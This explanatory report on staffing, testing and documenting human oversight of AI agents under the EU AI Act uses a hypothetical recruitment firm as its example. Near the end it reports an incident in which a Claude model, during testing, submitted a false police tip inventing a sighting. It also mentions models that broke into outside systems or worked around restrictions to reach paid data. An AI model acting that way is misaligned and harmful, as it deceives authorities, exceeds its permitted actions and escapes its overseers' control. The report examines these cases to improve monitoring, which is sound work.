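Suppose an overseer needs five minutes to notice a fault and two to decide to stop the agents, and the stop takes one more minute to reach every system. The agents keep working for those eight minutes and, at the firm's normal rate of 2,000 actions an hour, complete about 267 actions.

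Faults can also make agents faster. An agent caught in a loop may send the same message repeatedly, and one of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If each of the firm's agents acted every ten seconds, it would take 48 actions in eight minutes, and the whole fleet would take 9,600.

Alternatively, the software can pause the agents first and ask a person afterwards. The table is based on three assumptions: the software detects the fault within 30 seconds, an overseer picks up the alert at once, and a stop always takes a minute to reach every system.

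| Arrangement | Time until the agents stop | Actions at the normal rate | Actions at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer notices, decides and stops | 8 minutes | 267 | 9,600 |
| Software raises an alert, the overseer decides | 3.5 minutes | 117 | 4,200 |
| Software pauses, the overseer decides whether to restart | 1.5 minutes | 50 | 1,800 |

Most of the delay in the first row comes before the overseer makes a decision. Training overseers to decide in one minute instead of two would prevent 1,200 of the 9,600 actions, whereas a good alert would prevent 5,400. It would also help if the control software limited each agent to 20 actions an hour, twice the normal rate, because a runaway fleet could then complete only about 533 actions in eight minutes.

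Automatic pauses delay little of the agents' work. If an overseer needs ten minutes to establish that a pause was a false alarm, the agents fall behind by about 333 actions. Three false alarms a day would delay 1,000 of the day's 48,000 actions, or about 2%, and the agents could catch up later.

An automatic pause works only for faults that somebody has foreseen. A sudden rise in speed is easy to define as a trigger, but agents that misread a licence requirement work at their usual speed. A trigger based on the number of rejections would catch that mistake only if enough nurses applied that night. The firm should therefore use automatic pauses for the faults it can define and keep the overseer's stop button for the rest. Where even 50 wrong actions would be unacceptable, neither is fast enough, and the agents should only produce drafts.

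### When stopping does harm

Human intervention made the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that a valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators had the authority and the controls to stop the pumps, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading misled them.

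Overseers therefore need good information to use the power to stop a system well. At the recruitment firm, an overseer who sees rejections of electricians triple might halt the agent's work on that occupation, unaware that a client has just withdrawn forty vacancies. The screen should show such causes beside the figure. The loss in this case would be small, so the firm should still let the overseer stop the agent first and find out the cause afterwards.

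Some systems are dangerous to stop, even for a good reason. Perez notes that a sudden halt can injure people riding an escalator, and he treats a process plant as a separate type because it must be shut down in sequence. There may be no harmless way to switch off an agent that helps control a power grid or directs ambulances. The deployer needs people or simpler software ready to take over, and the overseer's mandate should be to hand control to them and order a full stop only as a last resort.

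Recruitment has milder versions of the same problem, in which simply stopping the agents can be unfair to applicants the fault did not affect. If the agents stop at 11 p.m. and a vacancy closes at midnight, applicants who ask for help with the form in the last hour will get no answer. If the agents stop after screening half the applicants for a post, the other half may miss the shortlist.

The firm can reduce this harm by giving its overseers three kinds of stop. The lightest blocks only final steps, such as sending rejections. The next limits the agents to reading and drafting. A full stop cuts off all their access. An overseer who is unsure can choose the lightest stop that removes the danger, and the firm can extend any deadline that falls during a stop. When agents are deleting data or seem to be evading a limit, the overseer should use the full stop immediately.

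### Whether overseers will take the blame

After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored problems with the pipes for weeks and the control room's design hid what was happening. Elish calls the operators' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest operator tends to absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it from criticism.

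Applied to Article 26(2), the objection is that an overseer appointed by the firm could be blamed, because they were on duty, for something the agents did that no overseer could have prevented. Fink raises a similar concern, reported by Leiden University, about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She describes this as setting the human up for failure. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that the AI Act presumes that overseers have almost superhuman abilities, since they must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop.

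Giving overseers real authority to override decisions partly answers this objection. The Polish advisers could not fairly be blamed for classifications their managers had forbidden them to change. Advisers with the power to override those classifications would have much less reason to complain that they were held responsible for something outside their control.

Giving overseers the power to stop the agents also makes it more appropriate to blame the overseers for harm, because power is one of the three conditions of moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out. This power does not improve the other two, knowledge and self-control. If a firm adds a stop button but leaves a confusing screen and an exhausting shift unchanged, it makes the overseer look more responsible without making them more able to prevent harm.

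In 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme. The driver's job was to take over in an emergency, and she had both the authority and a brake to stop the car. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls the driver a liability sponge and sees the distraction as a predictable result of watching a system that usually works. The driver still bears some responsibility, since people can choose not to watch television at work, but Htin's explanation suggests that a company that gives somebody hours of passive watching shares the responsibility for what they miss.

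Htin also describes how social workers who use predictive software can be blamed whether or not they follow it. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for following it if it discriminates. The firm's overseers would be in the same position if it disciplined them for both false alarms and missed faults. The clause on honest stops protects them from discipline for honest false alarms.

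Responsibility for the rest can be divided using the delay calculation. Of the 9,600 actions in the eight-minute example, an overseer who decided instantly could have prevented only the 2,400 taken during the two minutes of deciding. The firm and its vendor are responsible for the minute the stop took to work. Whoever designed the alerts is largely responsible for the five minutes before anyone noticed, unless the overseer was ignoring a clear alert.

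The firm should state in the mandate that overseers are accountable for failing to act on problems they could see and had time to stop, and that the firm is accountable for problems its screens, staffing or software kept them from seeing or stopping. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly proposes that the law take account of how well different human-in-the-loop arrangements can work, because many failures are outside the person's control. Htin would place the legal duties on companies, requiring deployers to design the work around human abilities and developers to demonstrate that their systems are robust.

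An internal document can give an overseer useful evidence, though it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging them or a newspaper from naming them. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, and a record that the overseer asked for a better alert in March and the firm declined in April makes it much harder for the firm to pass those duties down to the person on shift. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts before they ask why the operator missed one. At the recruitment firm, the overseer on duty should help write the account of each incident, and someone other than the manager who set the staffing level should sign it.

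## Testing and documenting that the oversight works

Written records help establish who is responsible for a missed fault. The firm also needs them for the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, because its inspectors will often arrive months after the shift in question. Rosters and certificates can show inspectors that qualified people were on duty, but the firm has to test those people to show that they would have noticed and stopped a serious error.

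### Which records to keep

The system's automatic logs are the only records below that Article 26 expressly requires deployers to keep. The firm keeps most of the others to prove that it met some other duty.

| Record | What it should contain | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments and mandates | Each overseer's name, dates of service, and powers to stop and restart agents | Article 26(2) |
| Training records | Courses, test scores, drills, refreshers | Article 26(2); Article 4 for other staff |
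| Rosters | Who filled each seat and when, unfilled hours, agents running at the time | Article 26(2); national working-time law |
| Logs | Whatever the system records automatically, such as each action and its time | Article 26(6) |
| Notices to workers | Text, date, recipients | Article 26(7) |
| Notices to applicants | Text, date, where applicants see it | Article 26(11) |
| Risk and incident reports | What the firm knew, when, and whom it told | Article 26(5) |
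| Data protection impact assessment | Risks to applicants' personal data and the safeguards | Article 35 GDPR; Article 26(9) |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The six points of Article 27(1) | Article 27, for certain deployers |

The roster should show who actually signed in. Much of that data should exist already, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *CCOO* (C-55/18, 2019) that member states must require employers to have a reliable system for measuring daily working time. A roster with no unfilled hours is hard to believe, because illness alone should leave about four shifts a week short of someone at the recruitment firm. A gap does the firm little damage if the same record shows that the software paused 35 agents until a replacement arrived.

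Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on those workers. The firm's agents screen outside applicants, who get a separate notice. The firm would have to notify its own staff if they applied for internal posts through the agents, or if it bought an AI tool to score overseers on their reviews, because evaluating workers' performance is also a high-risk use.

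Incident reports need exact times because serious incidents must be reported immediately. The definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the agents rejected applicants because of their sex, that could be a serious incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

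### How long to keep the logs

A deployer must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the vendor hosts the agents, the contract should entitle the deployer to a full copy.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts recording what its models did during security tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the record of that incident.

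Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further incident of similar severity. The recruitment firm's agents take about 8.8 million actions in six months, so it too would need software to search its logs. It should also list every place where its agents run, so that it knows which logs to search.

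The GDPR, however, allows the firm to keep the logs only as long as necessary, because they contain applicants' personal data. A workable rule would be to keep full entries for six months or until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, whichever is later, and after that to keep only figures that don't identify anyone.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The telephone company whose agent decides who may pay monthly would need an assessment. The recruitment firm would need one only if it provided a public service, which might include placing job seekers for a public employment office.

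On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment, with an explanatory notice on who must complete it and when. Its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), which requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- the period of time and frequency of use;
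- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

A deployer whose agents run around the clock should write its answers on period of use and human oversight side by side. If it enters "continuous" for the period and then describes a team that works office hours, its answers document a gap in oversight. If the recruitment firm had to complete the questionnaire, it could state under period of use that the agents take about 48,000 actions a day and screen applications at all hours, but send rejections only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Under human oversight, it could give the number of filled seats at each hour, the limit of 33 agents per seat and what happens when a seat is empty. It should also list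 each oversight measure from the vendor's instructions next to the role that carries it out.

The deployer must send the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority and update any answers that are no longer accurate. Cutting the night team from six to two, for example, would require an update. If a data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the deployer can refer to that assessment.

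The questions in the draft questionnaire may still change. The European Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. A deployer outside Article 27 could also use the questionnaire, since the six points cover much of what an inspector would want to know.

### What to measure

Records of staffing and training do not show how well people oversee the agents. Five figures can help a firm judge this, but each is misleading on its own.

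The share of faults that overseers catch is the most direct measure of whether the oversight works. But that share rises when the faults are easy to spot. The firm also has to count the decisions that overseers wrongly overturn, as in the final training test.

The average time overseers take to notice a fault leaves out the worst cases, which are the faults they never notice. Suppose overseers notice nine faults after five minutes each, and a reviewer finds a tenth the next morning, nine hours after it began. The average is five minutes without the tenth fault and almost an hour with it. The share of faults that overseers notice within ten minutes is a better figure, because it counts every unnoticed fault as a failure.

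The firm should measure time to stop until the last action in any outside system. Even if an overseer presses the stop button within two minutes, emails that the agents scheduled earlier may keep going out.

The override rate is easy to collect but easy to misread, because two overseers with the same rate can catch very different shares of the agents' errors. Suppose the agents are wrong in 3% of the cases that reach a person. An overseer who overrides exactly those cases catches every error, while one who overrides 3% of cases at random catches only about 3% of the errors.

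Time per review can expose impossibly fast reviews, such as full applications approved in 15 seconds each when a proper judgement takes six minutes. It is less useful for telling good reviewers from slow ones, because an experienced recruiter may need only 40 seconds to see that a required certificate is missing, and a case left open over lunch counts as a long review.

The figures are harder to misread when considered together. If overrides fall but overseers still catch as many test faults as before, the agents have probably improved. If overseers also catch fewer test faults and spend less time on reviews, they are probably letting through cases they should stop.

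### A test with planted faults

In live work, the firm doesn't know how many errors its overseers missed. It can find out by planting cases with known errors. The best test cases are real past mistakes with the details changed and an invented applicant. The software gives each planted case a mark the overseer cannot see, and uses it to keep the case from leaving the firm if the overseer lets it through. The firm should also plant correct decisions that look odd, to find out which overseers overturn too many decisions. Overseers and their representatives should know that the tests happen, but not when.

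Suppose one overseer catches 40 of 50 planted faults. The score is 80%, but with only 50 faults, luck plays a considerable part. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the overseer's true rate:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.8), *n* is the number of faults (50) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%, so the overseer may be missing anywhere from one fault in nine to one in three. If the firm requires 75%, it cannot tell from this test whether the overseer meets the standard. A score of 160 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%, which still includes 75%.

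The recruitment firm could plant 400 faults a quarter, or four or five a day among 1,440 escalations. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take about 27 hours of overseers' time a quarter. Each of the 31 overseers would receive about 13 a quarter, so collecting 50 for one person would take nearly a year. The firm should therefore judge the team every quarter and individuals once a year.

It should also split the team's results by hour and workload. In this invented quarter, "busy" means more than 12 cases an hour for each overseer:

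| Shift and workload | Faults planted | Faults caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, normal | 100 | 92 | 85% to 96% |
| Day, busy | 100 | 86 | 78% to 91% |
| Night, normal | 100 | 82 | 73% to 88% |
| Night, busy | 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| All | 400 | 320 (80%) | 76% to 84% |

Overseers caught 80% of faults overall but only 60% on busy nights. If the firm had tested only by day, it would have recorded 89%. Busy nights also matter more than their share of working hours suggests, because a fault that affects all 200 agents can itself cause many escalations at once. The firm could add a night seat, slow the agents down or restrict them to drafting at night.

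The intervals assume that each fault is an independent test. If the same few people work most nights, the night results partly reflect those individuals, and the intervals are too narrow. The firm should also record how long each overseer had been on shift, since vigilance tends to fall with time on task.

Planted cases test only the person who receives them. To test the alerts as well, the firm can set up a copy of the agents to misread a licence requirement and time how long anyone takes to notice. Neither test covers kinds of error that nobody has imagined, so reviewers still need to read random samples of real work.

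### A schedule for stop drills

An overseer who recognises a fault must also be able to stop the agents. A possible schedule for the recruitment firm is:

| Drill | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each overseer pauses an agent and reverses a rejection on a test copy | Every three months | Whether the overseer needs help |
| An overseer stops live work on one occupation | Monthly, rotating through the three shifts | Time until the last action in any outside system |
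| An overseer stops the whole live fleet | Twice a year, once at night | Time to stop, unfinished actions, time to restart |
| The shift leader calls the manager who decides on notifying the authority | Every three months, outside office hours | Time until someone answers |
| Two overseers sign out without warning | Twice a year | Whether 68 agents pause |

Stopping the whole fleet for 20 minutes in a live drill delays about 667 actions, but the delay is worth it to find out whether a revoked access key still works. The firm should repeat the relevant drills after any change to the agents, the outside systems or the control software.

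Drills also test the assumptions behind the staffing plan. If the plan assumes overseers notice a fault within five minutes but they actually need 12, the agents keep working for 15 minutes instead of eight and take 500 actions instead of 267.

If twelve monthly drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The firm should therefore not cancel the drills after a year without failures.

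### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident at Anthropic shows how long actions that go wrong can remain undiscovered when they don't set off an alert. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

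Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. They then found the submission marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

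Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper describes four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

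This did not breach Article 26, because it happened in an American developer's own testing and the article's duties do not yet apply to anyone. But a deployer could easily be just as slow to discover a fault. The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72, even though the evidence was in its logs all along. If the recruitment firm's agents wrongly rejected 60 nurses a night and nobody noticed for 72 days, there would be 4,320 wrongful rejections.

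The police did not complain in those weeks because they had never seen the tip. Rejected applicants rarely complain either, since few of them can tell that the agents made a mistake. The firm should therefore not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its oversight works. It could search the logs every day for actions outside the agents' written purpose, such as sending a form to a website they have never used. If the firm cannot yet detect a harmful kind of action, it can remove the agents' ability to take it, as Anthropic did when it cut off internet access.

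### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

An inspector can find failures of oversight by comparing records from different systems. If the sign-in data show four filled seats and the logs show 200 agents at work, the firm exceeded its own limit of 33 agents per seat. If one overseer approved 200 applications in ten minutes, that person spent an average of three seconds on each. A roster may also name someone whom the payroll lists as on leave.

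Other signs are harder to interpret. Months without a stop may mean that the agents worked well, but a firm that held no drills in that time can't know whether its stop button works. Identical reasons on hundreds of dismissed alerts may come from a drop-down menu, so the inspector should read a few of the cases. If a team catches every planted fault every quarter, the faults are probably too easy to spot.

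An inspector may learn more from talking to the people on shift than from reading the files. The inspector could ask an overseer to show how to stop work on one occupation, and to say when they last overruled an agent. If the overseer has to ask a manager for permission to stop the work, the mandate has not given them much authority.

### Inspections and fines

National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 26, with some exceptions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A deployer that buys its agents from a large AI developer should therefore ask which authority supervises them.

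Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to deployers, also lets authorities demand documents and data and inspect premises without warning. An inspector could choose one hour at random, such as 3 a.m. to 4 a.m. on a Sunday in March, and ask for:

- the names of the overseers on duty, with their mandates and test results;
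- the number of agents running and what they were permitted to do;
- the escalations and alerts from that hour, who answered them and how quickly;
- the latest planted-fault results for night shifts, and what the firm changed because of them.

A firm that really oversees its agents should be able to assemble this documentation in about a day. It is unclear how often anyone will ask for it. FRA (2025) urged the EU and its member states to give oversight authorities enough funding, staff and technical support. Without those resources, many inspections will probably begin only after a complaint or an incident report.

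An authority can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The July amendment extended that relief to small mid-caps, which Orrick describes as companies that exceed the size limit for small and medium-sized firms but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. At a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would be €3 million for a small mid-cap and €15 million for a company with 2,000 employees.

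The Act sets no such fine for breaching Article 4, so a firm that skips a general AI course for its accountants risks less than one that assigns an untrained person to oversee its agents.

These are maximum amounts, and the authority must consider circumstances including how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the firm was negligent, what measures it had taken and whether it reported the problem itself. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower figure for smaller firms. A firm that invents a roster after the event could therefore be fined more than one that admits nobody was on shift.

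Managers may worry that honest test results will be used as evidence against them. A record that overseers caught only 60% of faults on busy nights does prove that the firm knew of a weakness. But if the record also shows that the firm responded within a week by restricting the agents to drafting at night, it is evidence that the firm looked for a problem and dealt with it. The firm will find it hard to argue that it was not negligent if it changed nothing for six months.
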